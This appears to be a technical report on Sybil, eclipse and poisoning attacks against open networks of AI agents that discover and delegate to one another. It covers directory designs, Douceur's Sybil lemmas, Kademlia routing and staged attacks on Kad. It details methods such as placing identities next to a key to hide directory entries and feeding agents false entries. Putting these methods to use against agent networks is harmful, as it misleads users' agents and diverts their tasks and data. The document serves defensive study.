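# Sybil and eclipse attacks on decentralized networks of cooperating AI agents

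## How open networks of AI agents find and choose one another

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many participants in a computer network. In an eclipse attack, the attacker controls all of a participant's connections, so everything the victim learns about the network comes through the attacker. Both are old problems in peer-to-peer systems such as file-sharing networks and cryptocurrencies, where the members' own computers do the work of a central server. They matter again because engineers now build networks for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan steps, operate software tools and act on someone's behalf. In some of these networks, agents that belong to strangers look each other up and delegate tasks to one another.

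In a network of AI agents, an identity may be an account name, a cryptographic key or an address. A principal is the person or organisation that controls an identity, and one principal can control many identities. An agent delegates when it passes all or part of a task to another agent. To find a partner, it may consult an agent directory, which maps a wanted skill to agents that claim to have it, or an agent registry, a public record of agent identities that sometimes includes ratings. A network is open if anyone may add an identity to it, and closed if an owner or administrator decides who belongs.

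### One task from search to result

AGNTCY (2026), an open-source project that builds infrastructure for agents, demonstrates its directory software using the example of a user telling an assistant agent to book a flight to Tokyo and file the expense. The assistant describes what it needs, gets back a list of entries and picks one for each part of the job. It then checks each chosen entry's signature, hands over the work and passes the result to the user, relying at every step of this process on something it cannot observe directly.

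The assistant first does a lookup, which requires it to trust both the directory machine it reaches and whatever gave it that machine's address. If the answer is empty, the assistant cannot tell from that alone whether no agent books flights or somebody has suppressed the entries.

If candidates do arrive, the assistant trusts that the list is reasonably complete and that five names stand for five independent suppliers. The list may cover very little of the market. In *Trade-offs in Decentralized Agentic AI Discovery Across the Compute Continuum*, Dazzi, Mordacchini and colleagues (2026) simulated agent directories with 4,096 nodes, in which each agent advertised one of 50 skills, so about 82 agents shared a skill on average. A lookup counted as a success if it returned one matching description. Even when every lookup succeeded, the share of matching agents that a query found was 0.0122,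 or roughly one in 82. The simulation had no attackers, but it shows how much depends on which description a query returns.

The order of the list can matter as much as its contents. The sample program that AGNTCY published with its demonstration goes through the list in the order received and gives the job to the first candidate that passes a signature check and accepts the work. A more careful assistant would compare the candidates, but it would have to rely mostly on their advertising. In Agent2Agent (A2A), a widely supported protocol for delegation between agents, each agent publishes a list of its skills with examples of requests it can handle. Ghumare (2026), in the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, calls those examples "closer to product copy than to documentation". Where a directory also carries ratings or test scores, the assistant must trust that the raters are different people who actually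 used the service.

An agent can check some things about another agent's entry before contacting it. A valid signature shows who signed the entry and that nobody has altered it since. AGNTCY's *Security Trust Model* adds a check that the signing key belongs to the web domain in the agent's name. It also adds automated scans for malicious patterns in the agent's source code, when the entry links to it. In the sample program, a failed name check produces only a warning, and the job goes ahead. The *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026), which proposes its own infrastructure for agent identities, lists further questions to settle before first contact: who accepted the agent's identity, whether that acceptance is still current, and whether the discovery service has authority to list the agent. An agent that passes all these checks may still book flights badly or have the same owner as the agent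 next to it on the list.

Delegation then requires a more ordinary kind of trust, because the assistant may have to send the other agent a passport number and a means of payment. As Ghumare explains, A2A treats the receiving agent as opaque, so the client sees a task number and a sequence of states such as "working" or "completed", but not the other agent's model, memory, tools or plan. The client also does not learn whether that agent has passed the job on.

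The agent that does the work also sets the final state returned with the result. This is tolerable for a flight booking, since the assistant can ask the airline whether the booking exists. Other jobs have no such outside check. If the task was to analyse a dataset and write a report, confirming the answer may take nearly as much work as producing it.

### Many identities, captured contacts, false content

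Three different attacks can spoil the Tokyo booking.

In a Sybil attack, the five candidates are all one travel agency using five names. The assistant learns nothing by comparing their prices, because a single principal set them all. The two hundred satisfied customers who rated the winner may belong to the same principal. Each of these is a Sybil identity, which is one of several identities that a single party falsely presents as independent participants. An airline that openly runs one agent for bookings and another for refunds is not carrying out a Sybil attack, because it doesn't pretend the two are independent.

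Signing directory entries helps prevent impersonation but does little to stop a Sybil attack. *Agent Directory Service* (Muscariello and Polic, 2026), the draft specification of AGNTCY's directory, lets publishers sign entries through an account with a provider such as GitHub, Google or Microsoft. A stranger then cannot publish under a known company's name without taking over the company's account. But a Sybil attacker does not need anyone else's name, and can open five new accounts and produce a valid signature with each.

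In an eclipse attack, the attacker prevents the assistant from finding honest booking agents, even though they have published honest entries. The attacker can control all or nearly all of the assistant's contacts in the network, which cuts it off from everything else. Alternatively, the attacker can control the machines that store the directory entry for flight booking, which hides that entry from everyone.

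Poisoning is an attack on content, in which the attacker inserts a false entry, rating or result that honest participants then rely on, such as a skill that an agent does not have or an invented fare. The attacker needs only one identity to do this, so a network could fill up with false entries even if it limited every principal to one identity and connected all participants to one another.

In practice, an attacker can combine these methods by filling a victim's contacts with Sybil identities, then using them to send the victim poisoned entries. A defence against one attack may not stop another. Limiting the number of identities per principal does not stop a single identity from supplying false entries, and signatures that expose altered entries do not help an assistant that never receives the genuine ones.

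### Overlay networks and the "closest" node

How an attacker could gain control of a directory entry depends on how the directory divides its entries among machines. In a peer-to-peer network, each participant, or node, keeps a list of other nodes it can contact over the internet. These connections form an overlay network, in which neighbouring nodes can be on different continents. No node has a list of every member, so each relies on its contacts for information about the rest of the network.

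A distributed hash table (DHT) uses such an overlay to run a directory without a central server. It computes a key for each entry by running the entry's name through a hash function, which scrambles any input into a fixed-length number. Nodes have identifiers in the same range as the keys, and the nodes with identifiers closest to a key store its entry.

Kademlia, a design that Petar Maymounkov and David Mazières published in 2002, measures closeness with exclusive or (XOR). The XOR of two binary numbers has a 1 wherever their digits differ and a 0 wherever they agree, and the result, read as a number, is the distance between them. For example, suppose a network has six nodes with four-digit binary identifiers, and the skill "book flights" hashes to the key 11, which is 1011 in binary.

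| Node | In binary | XOR with 1011 | Distance to key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0010 | 1001 | 9 |
| 5 | 0101 | 1110 | 14 |
| 8 | 1000 | 0011 | 3 |
| 9 | 1001 | 0010 | 2 |
| 12 | 1100 | 0111 | 7 |
| 14 | 1110 | 0101 | 5 |

If the network keeps two copies of each entry, nodes 9 and 8 hold the one for flight booking. Node 12 ranks only fourth, even though 12 and 11 are consecutive numbers. XOR distance is smaller between numbers that share more leading binary digits, and 12 (1100) differs from 11 (1011) at the second digit.

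Suppose the assistant now runs node 5, which has addresses only for nodes 2 and 12. Node 12 is nearer to the key, so node 5 queries it for closer nodes, and it returns nodes 8 and 14. Node 5 then queries node 8, which returns node 9. Node 9 has no closer node to return, so the search ends after three queries. Each reply brings the search at least one binary digit closer to the key, which is why doubling the size of a network adds only about one step. Real Kademlia networks use identifiers of well over a hundred binary digits, and commonly keep around 20 copies of an entry and send about three queries at a time.

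The toy network also shows how both kinds of eclipse attack can work. Node 5 learned everything through node 12. If an attacker had controlled both nodes 2 and 12, node 5 would have seen whatever the attacker chose to show. An attacker could also target the entry itself. Identifiers 10 and 11 are vacant and lie at distances 1 and 0 from the key, so two newcomers with those identifiers would take over the entry from nodes 8 and 9. In Kademlia's basic design, newcomers are supposed to pick their own identifiers at random, but no authority checks that they do.

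DHTs can still be a sound engineering choice when attacks are not a concern. In the simulation by Dazzi and colleagues, which included only honest nodes, a Kademlia directory answered only 64% of queries when agents began searching immediately, but all of them after a short warm-up, using about 17 lookup messages per query. It still answered every query when nodes kept leaving and returning. Pastry, an older DHT design, did as well with less traffic.

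### What exists, and who may join

A2A has the broadest support of the existing schemes, and its basic method of discovery uses no overlay. An agent publishes an agent card, a short file with its name, skills, addresses and login requirements, at a fixed path on its own web domain. According to the A2A Project documentation, this reduces discovery to "find the agent's domain". Anyone with a domain can publish a card, so A2A is open in the same sense as the web. Learning which domains to ask is the hard part, and it is left to search services, registries or manually entered lists. Ghumare reports that Google released A2A in April 2025, that version 1.0 became final in March 2026, and that more than 150 organisations support it, though that figure doesn't measure how many agents accept work from strangers.

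*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares several central registries. The registry for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that connects agents to software tools, lets anyone read it and anyone with a GitHub account publish to it. Publishers who want a name based on a web domain must also prove that they own the domain. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID is a managed directory for companies, with access rules set by the customer's administrators. Google has a similar product, and Google Cloud's *Call an agent using its registry A2A endpoint* lists the permissions a client needs to look up an agent. A central registry has no ring of neighbours for an attacker to capture, but everyone depends on its operator, and a registry that admits anyone with an account is still open to Sybil attacks.

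AGNTCY's Agent Directory Service is the closest to earlier peer-to-peer networks. It uses the Kademlia DHT and gives each agent's record a content identifier, which is a hash of the record, so any change to the record changes the identifier. A search takes two steps, which Muscariello and Polic illustrate with a query for agents that handle both natural language and finance. First, the DHT maps each search term to content identifiers. Each term returns two, and one identifier appears in both results. The DHT then maps that identifier to the nodes that store the record, of which there are two in this example. The searcher downloads the record from either node and recomputes the hash to check that it matches the identifier.

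The hash protects the second step well, because it exposes a storage node that hands over a doctored record. It protects the first step much less, because a list with an honest agent missing looks like a complete list. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (Muscariello, Pandey and Polic, 2025), an earlier description of the system, says that if the list for an optional filter such as "healthcare" fails to arrive, the search treats the filter as if it excluded nobody. That is sensible when a node has crashed, but when someone has suppressed the list, it widens the results to include agents that the searcher meant to rule out. The design assumes that the DHT's nodes may snoop but will follow the protocol.

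The directory uses the same Kademlia software as IPFS, a public peer-to-peer network for storing files, so research on attacks against IPFS applies to it, but only to the extent that strangers can add nodes to both networks. AGNTCY's statements differ on whether strangers can add nodes to the directory. When it announced version 1.0 in February 2026, AGNTCY (2026) wrote that anyone could publish agents without approval from a central authority. That is true of the software, which anyone may download and run, but not of the project's own production network. According to AGNTCY's *Running a Federated Directory Instance*, an outside organisation must submit a configuration file, wait for the maintainers to accept it, and have them authorise its "trust domain", the name under which the organisation issues credentials to its machines. The hosted public instance is read-only, and AGNTCY (2026)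 requires its users to be on an allowed list.

Singh and colleagues note that operators can leave discovery open in the AGNTCY design, though they often restrict which peers they accept. The project also invites outsiders to a staging testbed. AGNTCY's *Agent Directory Service* site describes the testbed as open but doesn't give the number of nodes or records in it.

ERC-8004, a standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, is the most open to newcomers, since anyone who can pay a transaction fee may register an agent. It defines three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a token that points to a file describing the agent and how to reach it. The reputation registry records feedback from clients. The validation registry records requests for independent checks of an agent's work, along with the outcomes. The blockchain prevents anyone from changing the records later, but it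 does not ensure that they were true when written. The standard is already in use, so researchers have been able to measure what people do with it.

Fully peer-to-peer networks of agents are mostly still at the research stage. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Planet as a Brain*, put online a network in which each agent host announces itself to one or more registry nodes; their DHT-based directory is a prototype. In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the agent that needs help instead broadcasts a short summary of the task, and agents that judge it relevant offer themselves. The evidence for this design consists of simulations and a prototype of one component.

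The same paper contrasts agent networks with file sharing. Someone looking for a file usually knows its hash and can check what arrives against it, but there is no such hash for the right answer to an open-ended task. Findings from file-sharing networks about lookups and neighbours should therefore apply to agent networks better than findings about content, which agents seem less able to check.

### Networks with one owner

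Many multi-agent systems in use today are closed. For example, a company writes a planner, a coder and a tester, connects them in one program and runs them on its own account. Outsiders cannot add agents, so the owner knows how many identities there are and the Sybil problem does not arise. The program also fixes which agents contact each other, so there is no overlay for an outsider to take over. An attacker who breaks into the company's servers could change all of these connections, but conventional security deals with that kind of break-in.

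A closed system's fixed membership doesn't prevent poisoning. If the planner reads a web page with false information and passes it on, the coder and the tester may build on it. The other two problems return as soon as one member hires an outside agent, because the owner doesn't control that agent's identity or the directory that supplied it.

AGNTCY's production network falls between open and closed. The maintainers decide which organisations can join, but according to AGNTCY, each organisation runs its own server for issuing credentials, so it can issue as many as it likes. If one partner added a thousand machines, their credentials would all carry that partner's domain, so other members could at least see that the machines had a common origin. An attacker would have to get the maintainers to admit several domains to pass for several independent organisations.

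## What proofs and simulations say about false identities and captured neighbours

Much of the theory of both attacks dates from 2002 to 2006, when researchers were designing peer-to-peer networks to store and share files. These networks might keep copies of a file on several strangers' machines so that no single stranger could destroy it. That protection fails if one party owns all of those machines, so designers wanted to know whether a network could ensure that its members were different people.

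*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) argues that a network without a trusted authority practically cannot ensure that each identity belongs to a different participant. The argument consists of a simple model and four lemmas with very short proofs.

### A world that favours the defender

The model contains principals, which Douceur calls entities, and one shared channel that delivers each principal's messages to all the others within a fixed time. Honest principals follow any protocol the designer chooses, while attackers may do anything their resources allow. Everyone can create keys and sign messages, and nobody can break standard cryptography. Each honest principal presents one identity, and each attacker presents as many as it can. The designer wants a rule that lets honest principals accept every genuine identity and no Sybil identities.

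Douceur's model deliberately assumes better network conditions than the internet's, where messages get lost and attackers can flood a victim with traffic or cut it off. If attackers can pass as many participants even under these conditions, improving the network will not stop them. The model excludes private cables between machines, however, because a cable already identifies a separate machine at the other end.

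With no authority to consult, an honest principal can either test a stranger itself or rely on identities that it has already accepted.

### Testing strangers directly

Two identities can show that they belong to two principals only by doing something that one principal could not do alone, so a test must use up some limited resource. Douceur describes three such tests. The tester can demand replies within a short time, which limits how many an attacker can send. It can give each identity a large amount of incompressible data to store and later ask for excerpts. Or it can send each identity a random number and require it to find values to put before and after that number so that the hash of the whole ends in a given number of zero bits. Each additional zero bit doubles the expected work, but checking an answer takes a single hash.

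Lemma 1 shows that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest member can present ρ identities, rounded down to a whole number. An admission test has to be easy enough for that member to pass. Since ρ such members could pass ρ tests between them, an attacker with their combined resources can do the same alone. If a network sets its puzzle for an old laptop, the owner of a machine fifty times as fast gets fifty identities. The lemma depends only on participants' resources, so it should apply equally to an agent network that admits members by such tests. A rented data centre could have far more than fifty times the resources of a hobbyist's computer.

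Lemma 2 shows that if the tester does not examine all identities at the same time, one attacker can present an unlimited number. The attacker passes the test under one name, then reuses its processor to pass under the next. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) points out that solving puzzles in advance has the same effect.

Storage is a partial exception, because a tester can keep asking for new excerpts, which forces an attacker to hold the data for all its identities at once. But the test works only if the data fills most of a member's disk, which leaves little room for the network's own work. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) extends the point about reuse by proving that when a resource can be divided, reused and moved between identities, an attacker can maintain its influence without using up resources in proportion to time.

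### Relying on other members

No large network can test everyone at the same moment, so its members might share the work. For example, a member might accept any stranger that q already accepted identities vouch for.

Lemma 3 shows when vouching fails completely. Suppose q, the number of vouchers required, is 10. Ten attackers, however weak, can each get one identity accepted honestly, and those ten identities can then vouch for any number of Sybil identities. Fewer attackers can do the same if they have more resources. Three attackers need the combined resources of 13 minimal members: ten for the vouchers, and three to cover what may be left unused because each attacker can present only whole identities. The rule must therefore require more vouchers than the attackers can supply, and in an open network nobody knows how many that is.

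Lemma 4 shows that if honest members run their tests at different times, one attacker with minimal resources can obtain |C|/q identities (again rounded down), where |C| is the number of honest members. With 1,000 honest members and q = 10, the attacker can divide them into 100 groups of ten and present a different identity to each group in turn, passing all ten tests before moving on. It ends up with 100 identities, each vouched for by ten honest members who tested it properly. Those members could not know that the same machine was taking tests under other names at other times.

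The two lemmas together imply that the attacker in this example can create an unlimited number of identities, because it now has 100 accepted ones and needs only ten to vouch for each new one. With 1,000 honest members, q would have to be at least 32 to block this route for a single attacker, and every honest newcomer would then also need 32 accepted identities to vouch for it.

Coordinating the tests would close this gap, but a newcomer would then have to satisfy many testers at once. Whether it can do so depends on the resource being tested. Puzzles can be combined so that one solution answers all the testers, and a tester can catch an attacker who reuses a solution for two identities by comparing the two identities' answers. Storage tests probably cannot be combined, because disk space that holds one tester's data is not available for another's.

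Douceur concludes that, to prevent Sybil attacks without a central authority, a network would need members with nearly identical resources, tests that all members run on each other at the same time, and more members vouching for each newcomer than there are attackers in the whole network. The claim that no large network can meet these conditions is an engineering judgement that the lemmas don't prove, but it is hard to dispute for a network that admits both phones and data centres.

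### What the lemmas leave open

The result rules out a guarantee that distinct identities belong to distinct principals. A network may be able to manage without one.

If each attacker can present at most g identities, a system that tolerates a fraction φ of hostile identities tolerates a fraction φ/g of hostile principals. With g = 5, a system that tolerates a third of its identities being hostile tolerates a fifteenth of its principals being hostile. Douceur grants that this lower tolerance may be acceptable in some systems.

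Later defenses require less work from honest members relative to the attacker's. *Resource-Competitive Sybil Defenses* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2019) presents an algorithm that keeps the attacker's identities in the minority by making members solve puzzles, and makes honest members work hard only during an attack. Their average work per unit of time is of the order of J + √(T(J + 1)), where J is the rate at which honest members join and T is the attacker's rate of work. During a heavy attack, an attacker who does a hundred times more work therefore increases the honest members' work only about tenfold. High turnover makes such defenses harder to design, a problem that *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn* (2020) addresses.

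Another defence is to base influence on resources instead of the number of identities. Many blockchains give each participant influence in proportion to its computing power or the money it has deposited, so an attacker gains nothing by splitting one large holding among a thousand names. Their guarantees hold as long as the attacker's share of the resource stays below a threshold. This does not help an assistant that mistakes five names for five separate suppliers, because the number of names misleads it.

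Charging for identities is a less reliable defence than it looks, because one payment may cover several identities. In *Identity Amortization*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) used published prices for phone-verified accounts to calculate that assuming one phone number per account overstates the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

The lemmas also do not apply to networks that have an authority, and some networks rely on one implicitly. Douceur's example is CFS, a storage system that derived a node's identity partly from its internet address and so depended on the organisations that assign addresses. If those organisations changed how they assign them, CFS could become less secure even though its code stayed the same. Agent registries that require a GitHub account or a web domain depend on outside organisations in the same way.

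### Why genuine identities can still surround a victim

Even if an authority gives every node exactly one certified identity with a random identifier, colluding members, or someone who has broken into other members' computers, can still carry out an eclipse attack. *Defending against Eclipse attacks on overlay networks* (Singh, Castro and colleagues, 2004) therefore describes the eclipse attack as more general than the Sybil attack. Sybil identities make an eclipse attack easier, but a modest number of genuine identities may be enough.

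Nodes are vulnerable because they learn about new neighbours from the neighbours they already have. In a simple example, a fifth of all nodes are hostile and every node starts with a fair sample of the network. Each node then replaces each of its contacts by asking a random contact for a suggestion. An honest contact suggests someone from its own list, who is hostile with a probability of 20%, while a hostile contact always suggests another hostile node. The hostile share of the new lists is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1, or 36%. Over the next three rounds, honest nodes pass on suggestions from these worse lists, and the share rises to 59%, then 83%, then 97%, without anyone forging anything.

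Real protocols replace contacts more slowly than this, but simulations show the same drift. In *Eclipse Attacks on Overlay Networks* (2006), Singh, Ngan and colleagues simulated the attack on Pastry, the DHT design mentioned earlier, with 20% of the nodes hostile. Once the network had settled, hostile nodes filled over 70% of honest nodes' contact lists in a network of 1,000 nodes and over 80% in a network of 5,000.

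The attack was most successful in the top row of Pastry's lists, where the share of hostile contacts approached 100% in networks of 10,000 nodes or more. Identifiers are strings of digits from 0 to F, and the top row holds a contact for each possible first digit. About a sixteenth of the network therefore qualifies for any given place in that row, so the attacker has plenty of candidates to offer. A place in the fourth row requires an identifier that starts with four particular digits, and only one in 65,536 does. Nodes typically use the top row for the first step of a search, so whoever controls it sees most of their traffic.

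Networks with looser rules for choosing contacts are even more exposed. Some designs give each node a constantly refreshed random sample of the members. Brahms is an older protocol of this kind, designed to withstand hostile members. *AUPE* (Mukam, Bruneau-Queyreix and Réveillère, 2026) reports that under Brahms, hostile nodes make up 71% of honest nodes' samples when they are 24% of the network, and 80% when they are 28%. The paper's own protocol counts how often each identifier appears and discards some of the frequent ones. In simulations of 10,000 nodes, 26% of them hostile, it kept the hostile share of the samples close to 26%. The protocol requires some nodes to have tamper-resistant hardware, and the model assumes that no nodes join or leave and that something else already prevents Sybil attacks.

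### Leaving the attacker no choice of neighbours

In 2002 Miguel Castro and colleagues proposed a constrained routing table, in which only one node in the network is the correct entry for each place in a contact list. This defence removes the freedom in choosing contacts that the attacker exploits.

Suppose a node with the identifier 3A7F needs a contact whose identifier starts with 9. Ordinary Pastry accepts any such node. The constrained rule accepts only the live node closest to 9A7F, which is 3A7F with the first digit changed. A hostile neighbour can still recommend a hostile node, but the recommendation fails unless that node is the closest. If identifiers are random and the attacker holds a fifth of them, it will own the closest node about a fifth of the time. The hostile share of the list therefore stays at f, the hostile share of the network, instead of growing.

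Singh, Ngan and colleagues name two conditions for this to work. Each node must have exactly one identifier that it can neither choose nor forge, which requires a certificate authority. Each node must also be able to identify the live node closest to a given point, even if hostile nodes handle its search.

The second condition is difficult because one hostile node on the path can ruin a search. If a tenth of the nodes are hostile, a message that passes through four nodes has a 0.9⁴, or about 66%, chance of meeting only honest ones. Castro and colleagues proposed checking the answer and, if it looks wrong, searching again by several routes. To check, the searcher compares the gaps between the identifiers in the answer with the gaps around its own identifier. If an attacker with a fifth of the identifiers passes off its own nodes as the complete set around some point, the gaps will be about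 five times as wide as normal. If the gaps look too wide, the searcher sends copies of the message through different neighbours. With five independent routes, each with a 66% chance, at least one copy would get through 99.5% of the time. Real routes overlap somewhat, so they give less protection.

Pastry and similar designs normally keep searches fast by filling each place in a node's routing table with a nearby node. A rule that allows only one candidate per place prevents this. Nodes can keep two tables, a fast one for everyday use and a constrained one for when the fast one fails, but they then have to maintain both, and repeating failed searches adds traffic.

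### Limiting how popular a node may be

Singh, Ngan and colleagues wanted to let nodes keep choosing nearby neighbours. They observed that a group of attackers surrounding many honest nodes must appear in unusually many contact lists. Preventing any node from appearing in more lists than average therefore limits how many honest nodes the attackers can surround.

The bound follows from counting. Let a network have N nodes, a fraction f of them hostile, and let every honest node keep d contacts. Honest nodes then have N(1 − f)d places in their lists. If each node may appear in at most td lists, where t is at least 1, the hostile nodes can fill at most Nf × td places. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the largest possible hostile share:

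f′ ≤ ft / (1 − f)

When the limit equals the average, t is 1 and hostile nodes fill at most f/(1 − f) of the honest nodes' contact places, where f is the hostile fraction of all nodes. If 200 of 1,000 nodes are hostile and each node has 16 contacts, the honest nodes have 12,800 places and the hostile nodes can fill at most 3,200 of them, or 25%. The limit has to be tight because the bound rises to 50% at t = 2 and to 100% at t = 4, where it no longer restricts the hostile nodes.

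The network must also limit how many contacts each node may list. Otherwise hostile nodes could list every honest node and use up its allowance for being listed, leaving honest nodes unable to list one another.

Singh, Ngan and colleagues first simulated perfect enforcement, in which the program gave each node the identities of those over the limit. A fifth of the nodes were hostile, and the limit applied separately to each row of Pastry's lists, where the average is 16. The table shows what share of honest nodes' contacts were hostile.

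| Limit per row | 1,000 nodes | 5,000 nodes | 10,000 nodes | 20,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| 32 | 24% | 29% | 31% | 37% |
| 48 | 24% | 31% | 35% | 45% |
| 64 | 24% | 33% | 38% | 48% |
| None | 24% | 35% | 42% | 50% |

The result for the tight limit matches the formula, while the looser limits do little against the attack in large networks. Nodes in this experiment preferred nearby contacts, which hinders the attack somewhat, especially in small networks. This probably explains why the smallest network was safe even without a limit. The tight limit made messages about 25% slower in the largest network, because nodes could not always connect to their preferred neighbours.

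### Auditing without revealing who asks

In a real network, no program has a record of which nodes are over the limit, so the nodes have to check one another. Each node keeps a list of the nodes that count it as a contact. An auditor asks a contact for this list and drops the contact if the list is too long or if the auditor's name is missing.

A hostile node that knew who was auditing it could cheat by returning a short list that included the auditor. The auditor therefore sends its question through another node, chosen from a set shared by everyone who audits the same target. If the limit is 16 and a hostile node appears in 24 lists, it has to pick 16 of the 24 names to report, so it includes the auditor only two times in three. The more lists the hostile node appears in, the less likely it is to include the auditor. Each reply carries a signature and a random number from the question,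 so nobody can forge an answer or reuse an old one.

The relay may be hostile too. It can tell a hostile target who is asking, or drop the question so that an honest target seems not to respond. One unanswered question therefore doesn't prove that the target is hostile. The team tested a design in which each audit sends 24 questions through varying relays. A node passes if it answers at least 12 correctly, even if it leaves the rest unanswered, but it fails if it returns a single signed list without the auditor's name.

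An honest node fails the audit only if at least 13 of the 24 relays are hostile. Singh, Ngan and colleagues put the probability of this false alarm at under 0.02% when up to a fifth of nodes are hostile, though their formula gives 0.022% at exactly a fifth. When a quarter of nodes are hostile, the probability of a false alarm is about 0.2%, and an audit has at least a 95.9% chance of catching a node that exceeds the limit by 20%.

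They then simulated auditing itself in a network of 2,000 nodes. Hostile nodes, a fifth of the total, attacked from the start and answered audits in the way that best avoided detection. After an hour and a half, they held about 40% of the places in honest nodes' neighbour lists. Nodes then began auditing, sending each neighbour one question every two minutes, and within two more hours the hostile share had fallen below 25%. After ten hours, audits had wrongly cut about 100 of some 96,000 connections between nodes. The auditing took about two messages per node per second.

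The defence requires certificates, because without them a node that fails an audit can simply take a new identity. It also uses constrained routing tables to find the relays safely, so it supplements the 2002 design.

Turnover also limits auditing. An audit of 24 questions at two-minute intervals takes most of an hour, and a node that leaves sooner does so before the audit can reach a verdict. The results held when 5% or 10% of nodes left and were replaced each hour. At 15%, an average stay of about seven hours, the hostile share of the top row stayed above 30% until nodes audited twice as often. Nodes in some file-sharing networks stayed for much less time. If these findings carry over to agent networks, they favour directories that run on permanent servers over networks in which every short-lived agent is itself a node. This inference assumes that neighbours in the agent network can also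 observe one another for hours.

Auditing is also unsuited to networks in which some nodes are popular for good reasons. The file-sharing program KaZaA had "superpeers" that each served many ordinary nodes, and a limit on popularity would have ruled them out. Auditing would likewise flag a busy agent registry as suspicious.

### One victim at a time

The bound of 25% is an average over all honest nodes, and an attacker may want to isolate only a few of them. In the example with 1,000 nodes, hostile nodes can fill 3,200 places, which is enough to take every place in the contact lists of 200 honest nodes and none of the places in the other 600 lists. Every hostile node would still be within its limit and pass its audits.

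Pastry's rules about which nodes may fill which places make this harder than it looks from the arithmetic. Singh, Ngan and colleagues add that where nodes prefer nearby neighbours, the attackers would have to be close to the victim in the physical network, but they list such localised attacks as an open problem. *Mitigating Eclipse Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Networks*, by Germanus, Roos and colleagues, showed that a few hostile nodes can block access to a chosen target in several DHT designs, including Kademlia, if their identifiers are close to the target's. Searches converge on nodes with identifiers near the target's, so most of them reach a hostile node at the end. The proposed remedy makes part of the search random, so that it sometimes reaches the target from farther away.

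More recent theory focuses on detecting isolation rather than preventing it. Alpturer, Doumanidis and Zohar (2026) acknowledge in *AetherWeave* that no protocol can absolutely prevent an attacker from splitting a network. A newcomer whose first contact is dishonest sees only what that contact lets through and has nothing to compare it with. Their protocol requires each node to lock up a deposit instead of holding a certificate. In every round, a node draws a random sample of the possible identifiers and asks its contacts for all the members they know whose identifiers fall within it. An attacker cannot add extra members to the answer because it has no deposits to back them, so it can only leave out honest ones, which makes the answer too short. In a simulated network of 10,000 nodes, each node expects about 400 members in the answer and raises an alarm if it gets far fewer.

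There is a proof that, with high probability, either the honest nodes remain connected or most nodes in any smaller part of the network that is cut off will raise an alarm. The proof covers an attacker who knows every node's secret random choices, but it assumes a limit on the attacker's share of the deposits. The alarm prompts the node's operator to look for a different first contact but does not repair the connection itself, though it provides more information than an assistant gets today from an empty answer.

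### From the model to running software

All these bounds assume a value for f, the hostile share of the nodes or deposits. An operator can use them to work out what happens at 20%, but not whether an attacker could reach 20% or how much that would cost. Both depend on how the network hands out identities and how many honest members it has. For example, 1,000 hostile nodes make up 1% of a network of 100,000 but two-thirds of a network of 1,500.

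Simulation results also depend on how realistic the simulated network is. Singh, Ngan and colleagues tested an earlier proposal that nodes could resist eclipse attacks just by preferring nearby neighbours, since an attacker cannot be near everyone. On an artificial map of the internet with 5,050 routers, this worked fairly well, and the hostile share of contact lists fell below 30% within ten hours. They then repeated the experiment with the same protocol and attackers, but used delays measured between real internet hosts. The protection was much weaker and shrank as the network grew, because many real hosts are about equally far from one another.

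Simulations test only the attack strategies that researchers program into them. In the 2004 experiments, hostile nodes simply refused to answer risky audits, and Singh, Castro and colleagues wrote that they were still looking for the attacker's best strategy. In the 2006 experiments, hostile nodes chose more cleverly when to answer, and the researchers found another strategy that sometimes gained attackers 1% to 2% more connections. That gain is small, but the people who found it had designed the defence, and a real attacker would have more reason to keep looking.

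In the newest work, Alpturer and colleagues built their protocol into Prysm, a widely used Ethereum program, but ran at most 100 nodes at once, all on one server. In their larger simulations, they assume that any two nodes can connect directly, which is often untrue of computers behind home routers. They also leave open whether nodes could detect an attacker who behaves well while the nodes look for contacts and then drops the connections.

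Deployed programs also contain many small decisions that these models leave out, such as how many contacts to accept from one block of internet addresses, or which contacts to remember after a restart. A proof about Pastry or Kademlia doesn't show whether those decisions are right in a particular program, and finding out requires attacking the program itself.

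## Attacks that researchers staged on running peer-to-peer networks

Between 2007 and 2026, researchers attacked the software of four public networks: Kad, which file-sharing programs used to look up files; the cryptocurrencies Bitcoin and Ethereum; and IPFS, the storage network whose Kademlia software AGNTCY's agent directory also uses. The researchers mostly connected their own computers to the public network and attacked only those. This let them test real software connected to strangers' computers, with little or no harm to other users. So most figures for attacks on a whole network are extrapolations.

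### Kad: millions of nodes and no check on identity

Kad was the Kademlia directory used by eMule and aMule. It mapped keywords to files, much as an agent directory maps skills to agents. In *Exploiting KAD*, Steiner, Biersack and En-Najjary (2007) found between 3 and 4.3 million nodes each time they explored the full network. A node could choose its own identifier, and one computer could run thousands of nodes.

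To hide a keyword, the team placed Sybil identities closer to its key than any genuine node. Eight identities were enough to capture every search for the keyword. In a measurement with 32 Sybil identities on one machine, hiding the common word "the" drew 186 kilobytes of traffic per second, while hiding "dreirad" (German for "tricycle") drew 32 kilobytes per second. Honest nodes still stored the genuine entries, but searches no longer reached those nodes.

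In *Attacking the Kad Network*, Wang, Tyra and colleagues (2008) exploited a weakness without needing to create new identities. A Kad node kept its identifier when its internet address changed, so a user who switched connections could keep the same contacts, which was convenient in a network where the median session lasted seven minutes. But nodes accepted a new address for a known identifier without checking whether the sender owned that identifier or whether the old address still worked. An attacker could therefore redirect existing entries in other nodes' contact lists to itself.

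The team tested this on 11,000 to 16,000 of its own nodes, connected to the live network. A Kad search queries three contacts at once, so it survives if one or two have crashed. But querying three also makes the search more likely to reach a hostile contact, which does more damage than a silent one because a single misleading reply can make the search fail. If an attacker holds a share p of the contacts, the chance that at least one of the three is hostile is 1 − (1 − p)³, or 78% when p is 40%. The measured failure rate at 40% was slightly lower.

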